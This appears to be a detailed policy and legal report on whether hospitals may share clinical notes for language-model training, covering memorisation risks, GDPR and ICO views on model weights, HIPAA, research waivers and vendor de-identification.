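None of these studies tests what the developer proposes to the hospital group. The notes would be a very small share of the pretraining data for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer would then post-train the model to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse certain requests. The models in the studies were much smaller, and the family-practice model had no post-training after it was trained on the notes.

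The developer's model would probably memorise less, because its training data would be enormous and varied and the developer might show it each note only once. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which general models reproduced only about 0.1% of the training text tested, and they suggest that medical models memorise more because medical text is so uniform. But a low rate can still affect many people. If a model could reproduce part of 0.1% of the hospital group's 10 million notes, 10,000 notes would be affected.

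A larger model could retain more of a patient's record. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron reproduced text for 21.78% of the guidelines tested, about twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version. But a larger model won't necessarily memorise more, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the best point. Ronaghi and colleagues cite experiments in which memorisation depended on both how often and when the model was trained on the data, and a developer that considers clinical notes especially valuable might repeat them or save them for the end of pretraining. The experiment with favourite numbers also shows that being a small part of the data doesn't protect text that the model is trained on repeatedly.

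The effect of post-training is also uncertain. Ronaghi and colleagues write that it could make a model less likely to continue a note word for word, but might also make it more willing to answer a direct request for a patient's history. Post-training has not always prevented leaks in general-purpose models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers extracted training text, including contact details, from a commercial chat model by prompting alone.

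The hospital group could ask the developer to measure the risk. Before handing over any notes, the group could withhold those of a random sample of patients for comparison, and add notes about invented patients with random details. The developer would test the model after pretraining and again after post-training, using the kinds of facts that relatives and hospital staff know. It should report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average, and run the same tests on a deliberately overfitted model to show that the tests can detect memorisation. The hospital group should agree all this in the contract, because a proper comparison is impossible once every patient's notes are in the training data.

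## Does the law treat the trained model itself as patient data?

After training, the developer can delete the hospital's files but still holds the model's weights. If the weights count as personal data, the developer needs a legal ground to store them, patients have rights over them, and a customer who downloads them takes on duties too. European regulators disagree about whether weights are personal data. US law barely addresses the question, although two American providers of research data have answered it in their terms of use.

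### The Hamburg argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data. Software splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In some contexts, training makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would produce *Mühe*, the German for "effort". According to the paper, the weights record how such fragments go together but do not contain the name.

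The authority then compares tokens with information that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something the person owns. The token "ller" does not, and neither does its mathematical relation to "Mü". If the weights hold no information relating to a person, it doesn't matter what means a developer has for identifying people. Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

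Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the authority doubts that this changes the legal position. It argues that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and that an attacker needs the original data to check. It also discounts a well-known $200 attack, because the $200 covered 25 million queries but not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. In its view, such attacks may take too much work to be a realistic way to identify people, and deliberately defeating a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

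The argument about tokens is too broad because it would also exclude databases and compressed files, which can hold personal data. A single letter in a hospital database identifies nobody, and a compressed file contains no readable words. The authority rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore the whole training set. But a patient whose record is recovered suffers the same harm even if all the other records are lost.

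The argument about effort is stronger, but later evidence has weakened it. In the family-practice experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, a name, a date of birth and the details of one appointment were often enough to obtain a diagnosis. A relative who knows those facts needs no technical skill to do the same, and may believe the answer without checking it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorised data can make the model itself personal data. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

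The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, and would ask for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies someone. Staff using a hospital assistant type patients' names all day, while users of a contract-drafting tool have little reason to. This approach suits a company that controls its own product, but it is hard to apply to published weights because anyone can build any application on them.

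### What the EDPB wants developers to prove

Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National regulators judge each case, considering all the means that the developer or others are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

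The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", which is a problem for a large archive. If the best available prompt had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something about any given patient, each patient might consider the risk tiny, but about 100 patients in a million would still be exposed. A regulator could reasonably focus on either figure.

The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that regulators should look at:

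- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it removed or coded identifiers before training
- whether the training method limited the influence of individual records
- what the developer did to stop the model from outputting personal data
- how the model stood up to known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat or reconstruct training data
- audits, risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, and the instructions given to organisations that deploy the model

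IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to create a new procedure and a template for this assessment. If a developer cannot document that its model is anonymous, a regulator may find the developer in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting any patient's record from the model. Under the Hamburg view, the developer would not have to prove anything about the weights.

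### Using a model after unlawful training

Both views treat the training as a breach if the hospital had no right to hand over the notes or the developer had no right to train on them, but they also differ on the consequences. The Hamburg authority holds only the developer responsible, and lets customers use the model lawfully as long as they handle their own prompts and outputs properly.

According to the EDPB, the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so unlawful training does not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, a customer that deploys it must make a reasonable check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, including asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch describes this as a heavy burden of checking and documentation. If the developer deploys such a model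 itself and relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, the unlawful training weighs against that claim.

This gives developers a strong reason to prevent memorisation. It also means, awkwardly, that a developer could obtain notes unlawfully, train carefully, and keep selling an anonymous model, though a regulator could still fine the developer for the training. According to the opinion, regulators can also order a developer to erase a dataset or the model itself, if national law allows and the measure is proportionate.

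The opinion does not analyse the special rules for health data, which would make the developer's position harder. If the weights contain patients' diagnoses, anyone responsible for them needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data. Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that no exception applies neatly to developing models. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping suggest that the ban may sometimes not apply to sensitive data collected incidentally. One condition is that the developer did not intend to collect the data, which rules out a developer that asks a hospital for 10 million notes.

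### The UK regulator's position

The ICO has said since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) disagreed with developers who had argued that their models do not "store" any. A generative model may embed training data in a form that lets people retrieve it, which the ICO considers a particular concern for open-access models. The ICO said it needed more research to understand when and how this happens. It also warned developers against equating personal data with "personally identifiable information", a narrower idea common in the United States. A developer that had removed only names and numbers could be making this mistake.

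Releasing the weights makes the developer's position more difficult. DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, from a group of UK regulators that includes the ICO, suggests that developers of open models might use licence terms to control how others use them. These developers would have to show that the terms work in practice. A developer that keeps its model closed may be able to rely more on technical controls.

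On 8 October 2026, the ICO reported on its supervision of the largest developers. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO had chosen 11 companies by considering how much of the British market they held, how likely they were to break the law, and whether they trained on riskier kinds of data. Ten made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

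An ICO report gives the regulator's position on whether foundation models may contain personal data and on how developers can lawfully use special category data, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk". The ICO also noted a growing number of reports that training data can be extracted.

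Some of the public commitments AI developers have made to the ICO are modest. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated a privacy policy to explain its purposes at each stage of model development, and that Apple promised more detail about its training data and filters. The ICO itself acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and it is raising the problem with the government. A hospital should not assume that a developer's commitments have solved that problem for patient records.

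### Model weights under HIPAA

HIPAA covers health information "in any form or medium", which seems broad enough to include weights that can reproduce a patient's identifiable history. But because HIPAA binds only certain organisations, the same weights could be protected health information at a hospital and outside HIPAA at a software company.

A hospital that trains on identifiable notes, as NYU did, should treat the weights as PHI unless careful tests show that they reveal nothing about individual patients. Otherwise, it could disclose patient records by publishing the model. If a developer works as the hospital's business associate, its contract must require it to return or destroy all PHI it still has in any form when the work ends, if feasible. If the weights contain PHI, the developer might have to destroy its model or continue protecting it under HIPAA.

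The hospital might instead have de-identified the notes under Safe Harbor. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of leakage could call into question whether the hospital meets the "actual knowledge" condition, but they consider the law uncertain. The answer probably depends on the evidence:

| What the hospital learns | Likely effect on Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Researchers have extracted text from other medical models | None, because general studies do not amount to actual knowledge |
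| The developer's model repeats one of its notes, with nothing identifying in it | Probably none, because the copied text still identifies nobody |
| The model outputs Mrs Alvarez's name | The file never qualified, because the software missed a listed identifier |
| The developer reports that it traced the choir leader who keeps bees | The hospital now has actual knowledge about that note |

If a hospital learns only after the transfer that a note could identify a patient, the original disclosure probably remains lawful, but the hospital could not send the same note again under Safe Harbor. This gives hospitals a reason not to ask for leakage tests, since the results may stop their next transfer. Expert Determination is better in this respect, because an expert can use the test results to assess the risk.

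### Data providers that treat models as derivatives

A data provider can avoid the argument about what a model's weights contain by specifying in its terms how trained models are treated. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this for controlled-access genomic data in a 2025 notice, NOT-OD-25-081. Researchers must apply to use this data and describe their project. The NIH treats generative models trained on the data as derivatives of it, because they might leak information about participants. Researchers may develop such models for an approved project, but they may not freely share them or keep them after the project ends.

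PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC hospital records, similarly tells researchers to treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information. Researchers who want to share such a model should do so through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original records. Me-LLaMA, the medical model that reproduced passages from MIMIC-III, is available on those terms.

These rules are cautious, since they apply however much a model has memorised. Their advantage is that nobody has to prove leakage first. They work for research models with a few hundred users, who can all sign an agreement, but would not work for a product with millions of customers. Nobody can separate the notes' contribution from the rest of a general-purpose model, so a derivatives clause would restrict the whole model, and few commercial developers would accept that.

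### Erasing one patient or deleting the model

If a patient asks for erasure, the Hamburg authority would apply her request to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the weights. The developer might have to delete a stored conversation about her and stop its chatbot from producing certain statements. If the weights contain her data under the EDPB's test, she has a much stronger claim that the developer must remove it from the weights too.

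A patient who wants her data removed may have trouble showing which data is hers. Article 11 of the GDPR relieves organisations of some duties when they cannot identify the person concerned. The ICO says that developers relying on Article 11 must demonstrate that they cannot identify the person, and must let people supply more information. If a patient's notes reached the developer without her name, she would therefore have to tell the company who she is and something about her medical history to have that history removed.

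Developers can reduce the computation needed to retrain without a patient's notes by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the model whose part contained the notes. This does not suit a single large general-purpose model. Most unlearning research instead involves adjusting the trained model's weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. To do this, the developer must keep or recover the notes it is trying to erase. The Hamburg authority warns that developers cannot adjust particular weights without risking the whole model's performance.

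Unlearning may also hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs, raised the figure to 83%. A hospital should therefore ask for tests after any compression or retraining that follows unlearning. If the developer has published the weights, unlearning does not change the copies other people have downloaded.

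The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete whole models. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, whose photo app had misled users about face recognition, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those users' photos. In 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's weight and other personal details without proper parental consent.

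These orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it obtained wrongly. They do not depend on whether the model contains anyone's data, so the Hamburg argument would be no defence. But both orders came from settlements, and the models were much narrower than a general-purpose one. A developer would fight hard to keep a frontier model if the notes were a tiny fraction of its training data, and a court might prefer a fine or an order to retrain. The FTC generally has no power over non-profit hospitals under its main statute, but it could act against a commercial developer that deceived patients.

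### Grading the risk of a leak

Tonekaboni and colleagues propose assessing leaks by degree. Their framework has two axes. One measures what somebody must already know about a patient to trigger a leak, from nothing at all to personal details such as a medication list. The other measures what the model reveals, from information that somebody could link to a patient to information that identifies the patient outright. Three of their hypothetical cases show the range:

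| Case | What the user starts with | What the model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A public tool generates brain scans | A general request for an MRI | A near-copy of a real patient's scan, without a name |
| A hospital tool completes a discharge note | "Follow up with cardiology" | Another patient's name and appointment |
| A researcher tests a public cancer model | A tissue image from a known patient | That the patient was probably in a breast cancer dataset |

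The first case calls for broad testing and strict access controls, because any user could cause the leak by accident. In the second, a clinician types an ordinary sentence and the model puts one patient's details into another's chart. In the third, the model reveals that the patient had cancer or was tested for it, without reproducing any record.

Tonekaboni and colleagues criticise current law for treating leaks with very different risks similarly once the information falls into a protected category. They also point out that the EU AI Act sets no thresholds for memorisation or membership inference. Their criticism is fair, but it understates how much existing law depends on context. Under both the GDPR's identifiability test and HIPAA's Expert Determination, whether information is protected depends partly on what recipients already know. The GDPR also requires stronger security where the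 risk is higher.

The framework also lacks a scale for how sensitive information is. Its second axis ranks information by how directly it identifies someone, so a patient's name would rank above an unnamed but traceable record of an abortion. The researchers say sensitivity should count too, and they acknowledge that regulators still need clear, testable criteria for deciding when a leak requires action.

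### The hospital group's finished model

Imagine that the developer has trained its model on the hospital group's edited notes and deleted the files. Tests with public facts reveal nothing. When testers add appointment details, the model reproduces identifiable parts of the records of 200 patients, including Mrs Alvarez. In the EU, the two views would lead to different results:

| Question | Hamburg view | EDPB view |
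|---|---|---|
| May the developer store the weights? | Yes, the GDPR does not cover storing them | Only with a legal basis and an exception for health data |
| What can Mrs Alvarez have erased? | Personal data in inputs and outputs | Her data in the weights too, unless an exemption applies |
| Must a customer investigate the training? | No | Yes, in proportion to the risk |
| What if the transfer was unlawful? | The developer answers for the training, but customers may use the model | Later use may also be unlawful |

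The developer would have a weak case if it argued that 200 patients out of a million is insignificant and that few people know anyone's appointment details. Relatives and hospital staff do know them, and the tests have shown that the leak is real. *EDPS v SRB* might help a customer with no realistic way of identifying patients, but not the developer that ran the tests. If the tests had found no leaks even with appointment details, the developer could plausibly meet the EDPB's standard, and the two views would lead to much the same result.

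The hospital group should plan for the EDPB's view, because the EDPB represents the EU's regulators collectively and the Hamburg paper gives the view of only one of them. The group could make the transfer conditional on the developer running those tests before release and retraining without the notes if the model fails. In the United States, a developer outside HIPAA could keep the same model even after the leak, so the group's contract may be the only thing that obliges the developer to protect those 200 patients.

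## Does model training count as research under US law?

A US hospital may disclose identifiable records for research without its patients' authorisation if an ethics board agrees to waive it. A developer that wants identifiable notes therefore has good reason to describe its model training as research. The legal definition of research is loose enough to cover a well-designed training project. The waiver is much harder to get, because the developer must promise not to pass on patients' information and may be unable to keep that promise once it releases the model. A hospital may share de-identified notes for any purpose, so a developer using them doesn't need to show that its training is research or get a waiver.

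### Systematic investigation and generalizable knowledge

HIPAA defines research as a "systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation, that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that AI development can meet both parts of this definition. A developer could show that its work is systematic by describing its goal, its process and how it will evaluate the result. Most developers already do this when they plan a training run and choose its benchmarks.

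Neither HIPAA nor the federal rules on research ethics define "generalizable knowledge". Lawyers usually take it to mean findings that apply to people or situations beyond those studied. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections says that publication is not the deciding factor, though many assume that researchers must publish their results. Work done for profit can also count as research. When HHS issued the Privacy Rule, its examples of research included a drug company recruiting patients for a study. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that systematic AI development "arguably" qualifies if the developer intends to apply the AI more broadly.

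That last step goes too far. A model that works on new patients generalises in the engineer's sense, but HIPAA's test for research is whether the project was designed to produce knowledge. If wide use were enough, any company that tested software on patient records and sold it to two hospitals would be doing research. The drug example doesn't support this either. A drug trial tests whether a treatment works, but manufacturing the pills afterwards isn't research. Adding hospital notes to training data simply to make a better chatbot is closer to manufacturing.

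Two other objections to classifying training as research are weaker. One is that the developer keeps the weights secret, but a company can learn something general without sharing it, and the definition doesn't require disclosure. The other is that customers will use the model for purposes nobody can list in advance. That is also true of much basic research, although not knowing the uses makes it harder to explain why the project needs patient records.

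A developer could probably satisfy the definition by building a study around the training. For example, it could train one model with the notes and one without, then measure how much the notes improve medical answers. The study would produce knowledge about training, and the definition doesn't require that to be the project's only aim. But selling the better model afterwards would be a separate activity, which the study would not turn into research.

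### What HHS has and has not said

HHS has not settled whether model training counts as research. Its guidance on HIPAA and research dates from 2002 and was revised in 2017. HHS last reviewed the guidance on 2 December 2026, and it does not mention AI.

In December 2025, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care, in a request covering regulation, reimbursement, and research and development (Rosenstein, *HHS Requests Information on Accelerating the Adoption of AI for Clinical Care*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that HHS should focus on protecting patients and their data instead of deregulating. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* (2026) reports that HHS received more than 7,000 comments. Officials said that the industry wanted better coordination between HHS agencies, help with implementation, and guidance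 on which AI tools work well. The steps they described, which included developing AI agents to manage heart disease and running a competition for tools to help caregivers, would not clarify for hospitals whether model training counts as research.

A proposed update to HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs how organisations protect electronic records, addresses training data more directly. According to *AI in Health Care*, it would establish that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data and prediction models that a regulated organisation maintains for covered functions. Hospitals would also have to keep a written inventory that includes any AI software handling PHI. The proposal would support treating some models as PHI, but it concerns how to secure the information, so a hospital would still need permission to train on it. HHS has delayed the final rule until July 2027, according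 to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026).

HHS amended the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, effective 19 January 2027. The changes are meant to improve coordination of care and involve patients more, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals must comply by mid-July 2027 and will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records (Pennic 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Faster access could make it easier for patients to donate their own records to a developer, which they can do without a waiver.

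For now, a hospital and its ethics board have to decide for themselves whether a training project is research. HHS could disagree with them in a later investigation.

### The waiver of authorisation

HIPAA normally requires each patient's authorisation to disclose records for research, as it does for other disclosures outside care. Under 45 CFR 164.512(i), two kinds of committee can waive that requirement: an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on people, and a privacy board, which considers only the privacy questions. At least one member of a privacy board must have no ties to the hospital or to anyone conducting or sponsoring the research.

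The board must find that the project meets three criteria. The first is that it poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, based on at least two plans and a set of written assurances. The table lists these three elements, then the other two criteria.

| Requirement, as HHS sets it out | Can a widely released general-purpose model meet it? |
|---|---|
| An adequate plan to protect identifiers from improper use and disclosure | Yes for the files, but for the weights only if they reveal no identifiers |
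| An adequate plan to destroy identifiers as early as the research allows, unless a law or a health or research reason justifies keeping them | Yes for the files, but doubtful for weights that have memorised identifiers |
| Written assurances against reusing the PHI or disclosing it to anyone else, with narrow exceptions | Only if customers cannot extract PHI from the model |
| The research could not practicably be done without the waiver | Probably, if it needs nearly the whole archive |
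| The research could not practicably be done without PHI | Usually not, because de-identified notes would serve |

A developer can encrypt the clinical notes, let only a few engineers open them and delete them on a fixed date. It could argue that deleting the notes destroys the identifiers, since the model's weights are something new. That argument is reasonable if the model retains nothing about individual patients. But if the model can still output a patient's name beside her diagnosis, deleting the notes has not destroyed her identifiers. The developer would be keeping them to sell the model, which is neither a health nor a research reason.

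The promise not to redisclose is even harder to keep. It has exceptions for disclosures that the law requires, for authorised oversight of the project, and for other research that HIPAA would permit. Disclosure to a paying API customer fits none of these. If that customer can extract a patient's history, the developer has broken its promise, even if unintentionally. Publishing the weights would be worse, because the developer could not withdraw them. The promise also limits reuse of the files, so the developer would need separate permission to train its next model on them, although developers routinely reuse training data in this way.

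The board has to assess these risks before training, when there is no model to test, so it could approve the work in stages. The first approval would cover training and testing inside a secure environment, and the developer could release the model only if the board was satisfied with the test results. HHS gives no figure for "minimal" risk, so the board would also have to decide how many exposed patients are too many.

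The cost of asking a million patients for authorisation is a good argument that the research is impracticable without a waiver, but a board could reasonably ask why the notes of the patients who agree wouldn't be enough. A developer studying rare diseases might need nearly every patient's notes, so it would have a better answer than one that simply wanted more medical text.

Most waiver applications for training a general-purpose model should fail because the training doesn't need protected health information (PHI). A chatbot learns almost nothing useful from patients' real names or record numbers, and the hospital can de-identify the notes without any board's approval. If the developer objects that removing dates also removes the course of an illness, it could ask for a limited data set, which keeps the dates and requires a data use agreement instead of a waiver.

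### Records available without a waiver

If training counts as research, HIPAA also allows the use of some identifiable records without a board's approval. Dead patients' records are the least protected of these. According to HHS, a researcher must state that the use is solely for research on dead people's information and that the information is necessary, and must document the deaths if the hospital asks. HHS does not list a promise to destroy identifiers or avoid redisclosure among the requirements. These rules could cover many notes in an archive that goes back decades.

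A careful hospital would still write those promises into the contract, because a dead patient's notes may describe her living daughter's inherited illness, and a model could repeat it. The developer would also have to explain why it needs identifiable notes when de-identified ones would do.

Researchers may also look at identifiable records to prepare a study, for example to check whether it is feasible, but they may not remove any PHI from the hospital. A developer could use this provision to read a sample of notes and judge their quality, but could not train a model on them and take the model away.

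Patients may be able to discover these disclosures by asking a hospital to account for certain disclosures it made in the previous six years. For research without authorisation that involves at least 50 records, the hospital may simply list every project that might have received the patient's information, with the researcher's name and contact details. It doesn't have to account for limited data sets, so a patient whose notes reached a developer in one may never find out.

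### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, applies to most federally funded research and some privately funded research. It defines research in the same way as HIPAA, but it governs whether researchers may study people without their informed consent, while HIPAA governs whether a hospital may use or disclose their records. A project may have to satisfy both.

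The Common Rule protects living people whose identity the researcher knows or can readily find out, so it does not cover research on dead patients or on notes that do not readily identify anyone. It may also not cover a developer that pays for its own training, though HIPAA would still bind the hospital that supplied the notes.

Even when a project involves identifiable records, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4) exempts some secondary research from the consent requirement. One of the two relevant categories, out of four, covers researchers who record the information in a form that does not readily reveal who the patients are, and who neither contact nor try to re-identify them. A developer that copies whole identifiable notes would not qualify under this category.

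The other category covers the analysis of identifiable health information when HIPAA regulates the researcher's use as research, health care operations or public health work. This suits a hospital's own staff, who remain bound by HIPAA throughout, but not an outside developer that HIPAA does not regulate. The exemption does not replace HIPAA's requirements, so hospital staff who don't need consent under the Common Rule may still need a waiver of authorisation.

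If no exemption applies, an IRB can waive consent under criteria much like HIPAA's, but it must also find that the waiver will not harm patients' rights and welfare. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. A board could therefore disregard concerns about chatbots' effects on medicine but still consider the risk that the chatbot being trained will reveal a patient's abortion.

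### A hospital that trains a model for itself

NYU Langone, which trained Lang1, had earlier trained a language model called NYUTron on its own notes. The title of the team's 2023 *Nature* paper, *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, makes a claim about health systems in general, which is good evidence that the project was designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that built the same model only to predict its own readmissions would have a weaker case that it was doing research, and might rely on the rules for health care operations instead.

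A project like this could meet the waiver criteria much more easily than the developer's. If the notes and weights stay inside the hospital, nobody has to promise that paying customers will never extract the notes. The hospital would still have to explain why it needs identifiable notes. It might say that researchers should test the model on unedited notes because doctors will use it on them. A board could accept that reason for testing and still ask the hospital to remove names before pretraining.

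A research waiver covers the study, so if the model's weights contain PHI, the hospital needs another permission to put the model into daily use after the study ends. It would also need to review the waiver's terms before sharing the model with another hospital.

### The Stanford study

Ronaghi and colleagues trained a model on identifiable family-practice notes to measure what it would leak. Stanford's IRB approved the study with a "waiver of consent", which is the Common Rule's term. HIPAA has its own waiver of authorisation, and the same board can grant both.

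This study is an unusually clear case of research. The team ran a controlled comparison, reported the results and released its code so that others could test their own models. It also needed identifiers, because no one can test whether a patient's name reveals her diagnosis once all the names are deleted. A commercial developer training a chatbot could not give that reason for using them.

The researchers also worked under a data use agreement with the American Family Cohort, which supplied the notes. They stored and processed the data in an access-controlled environment, and no clinical text left it. They checked the outputs for sensitive diagnoses using a secure version of GPT-5 approved for use with PHI.

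Those controls turned out to be necessary, because the model revealed patients' diagnoses to anyone who knew their appointment details. Publishing the weights would have exposed those patients. Other boards should consider this result when a developer proposes to train a model on identifiable notes for three passes and then release it publicly, because that developer would now struggle to argue that the privacy risk is minimal.

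### Weill Cornell and Loma Linda

Patient information can be exposed during research even when nobody intends to release a model. On 5 November 2026, for example, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people it did not name had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for processing by machine learning. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that they did this without the patients' permission and in violation of the institution's privacy policies. The report does not say that anyone trained a model on the information.

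The information included medical record numbers, scan numbers, dates and times, the names of facilities and clinicians, and details such as diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not include patients' names, addresses, phone numbers or financial details. Weill Cornell found no evidence of misuse. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

Leaving out the names did not de-identify these records. Safe Harbor also requires a hospital to remove record numbers and exact dates, and even a limited data set may not contain record numbers. The researchers may have thought the data were anonymous because no field contained a name.

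Weill Cornell learned of the problem on 6 September. The uploads took place between 10 and 20 June, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026). If so, the information had been in the tools for about eleven weeks before the institution could ask anyone to delete it. A company might train on uploaded text in that time, depending on its terms.

Ethics approval doesn't prevent accidental disclosures. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital system, disclosed that a file was accidentally uploaded to an outside AI platform in May during an IRB-approved study. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and some information about orthopaedic care. The hospital asked the platform to delete it. A board that grants a waiver should therefore ask what technical controls stop researchers from sending files to outside tools, as well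 as what the researchers have promised.

### The hospital group applies for a waiver

Suppose the developer asks the hospital group for all 10 million notes with the names left in. It promises to publish a paper on how much the notes improved its model, and it will then sell the model through an API. The paper might qualify part of the project as research. The group's IRB should still refuse the waiver, because the developer could use de-identified notes and cannot yet show that its customers will be unable to extract patients' information. If the developer paid the group anything, HIPAA's separate rules on selling PHI would also apply.

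The board could approve a smaller study. The developer's engineers would work inside the group's secure environment and train two small models, one with the notes and one without. They would compare the models on medical questions, test both for leaks, publish the results and leave the weights in that environment. The developer would then learn whether the notes are worth having before anyone hands over the archive. The engineers would still have to justify any use of real names, perhaps by testing whether de-identification reduces leaks.

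The developer would gain knowledge but no product, and it may not find that worthwhile. If the developer wants the notes for a model that anyone can use, the group should have an expert assess a de-identified copy instead of asking its IRB for a waiver. The developer would then not have to argue that building its product is research.

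## What may US hospitals and their vendors do without research approval?

HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records to run and improve its own services without asking patients or an ethics board. That permission rarely covers a product sold to others. Developers of general-purpose models benefit more from contract clauses that let a hospital's vendor de-identify the records and then use them for any purpose.

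### Running and improving a hospital

HIPAA's term for the work of running a hospital is "health care operations". The list in eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes quality improvement, clinical guidelines, care coordination, staff training, audits and business planning. A hospital that trains a model to predict which patients will be readmitted, so that nurses can phone them at home, is plainly trying to improve its care. A model that forecasts next month's demand for beds would count as business planning.

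To count as health care operations, an activity must be the hospital's own and relate to its work as a care provider. If quality improvement leads to a study, the study's primary purpose must not be to obtain generalizable knowledge. A hospital that mainly wants to reduce readmissions can therefore use identifiable notes as part of its operations and still publish what it learns. It needs patients' authorisation or a research waiver to use those notes if its main aim is a publishable finding.

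Training a vendor's general-purpose model fits this definition poorly, because the hospital would be using its patients' records to improve a product that also serves law firms and students. The developer could argue that a better model will improve care at the hospital, which will be one of its customers, but any such improvement would be a by-product.

Hospitals can sometimes disclose PHI for another organisation's operations without patient authorisation. The original Privacy Rule required authorisation for these disclosures, as Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains, and critics complained that the requirement obstructed quality reviews and fraud checks. HHS later relaxed it, but only for disclosures to other organisations that HIPAA covers, which usually excludes AI developers.

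Even when building its own tool, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This rule does not apply to treatment or to uses that the patient has authorised. A hospital predicting readmissions can justify using years of notes, but it should ordinarily remove names and phone numbers before training. A hospital that trains on unedited notes, as NYU did, should record its reason, for example that de-identification software also deletes the names of diseases named after people.

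### What a vendor may do with PHI

A hospital that hires a vendor to build such a tool must sign a business associate contract with it. Under the Privacy Rule, the vendor may use PHI only as that contract allows or as the law requires. The contract generally cannot permit anything the hospital could not do itself, but it may allow the use of PHI for data aggregation and for the vendor's own "proper management and administration".

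The Rule lets a vendor use patient information to manage its own business only where that use is necessary for proper management. This condition fits security checks and record-keeping much better than building a new product to sell, though a vendor might argue that improving its product is part of managing its business.

Data aggregation means combining several hospitals' records for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. A vendor could pool records from twenty hospitals to build a sepsis alert for all twenty. It might later sell the alert to other hospitals, arguing that it trained the model for the original twenty and that the weights contain no PHI. That argument is plausible if the vendor decided to sell more widely only after building the alert, but weak if it planned to do so from the start. Morgan Lewis, a US law firm, warns in a 2026 guide that sharing a vendor "does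 not, by itself, authorize broad secondary use of PHI".

### The right to de-identify

Most of these limits no longer apply once the vendor de-identifies the data. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* concerns organisations that exchange records between care providers, but its reasoning applies to any business associate. Removing identifiers is itself a use of PHI, so the vendor's contract must permit it. Once the data meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, the vendor may use it "for any purpose", subject to other laws.

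A company that transcribes a hospital's notes must return or destroy them when the contract ends, if feasible. But if the contract includes a sentence allowing the company to de-identify the notes, it can keep a de-identified copy indefinitely, train its own products on it and sell it, without the agreement of patients or an ethics board.

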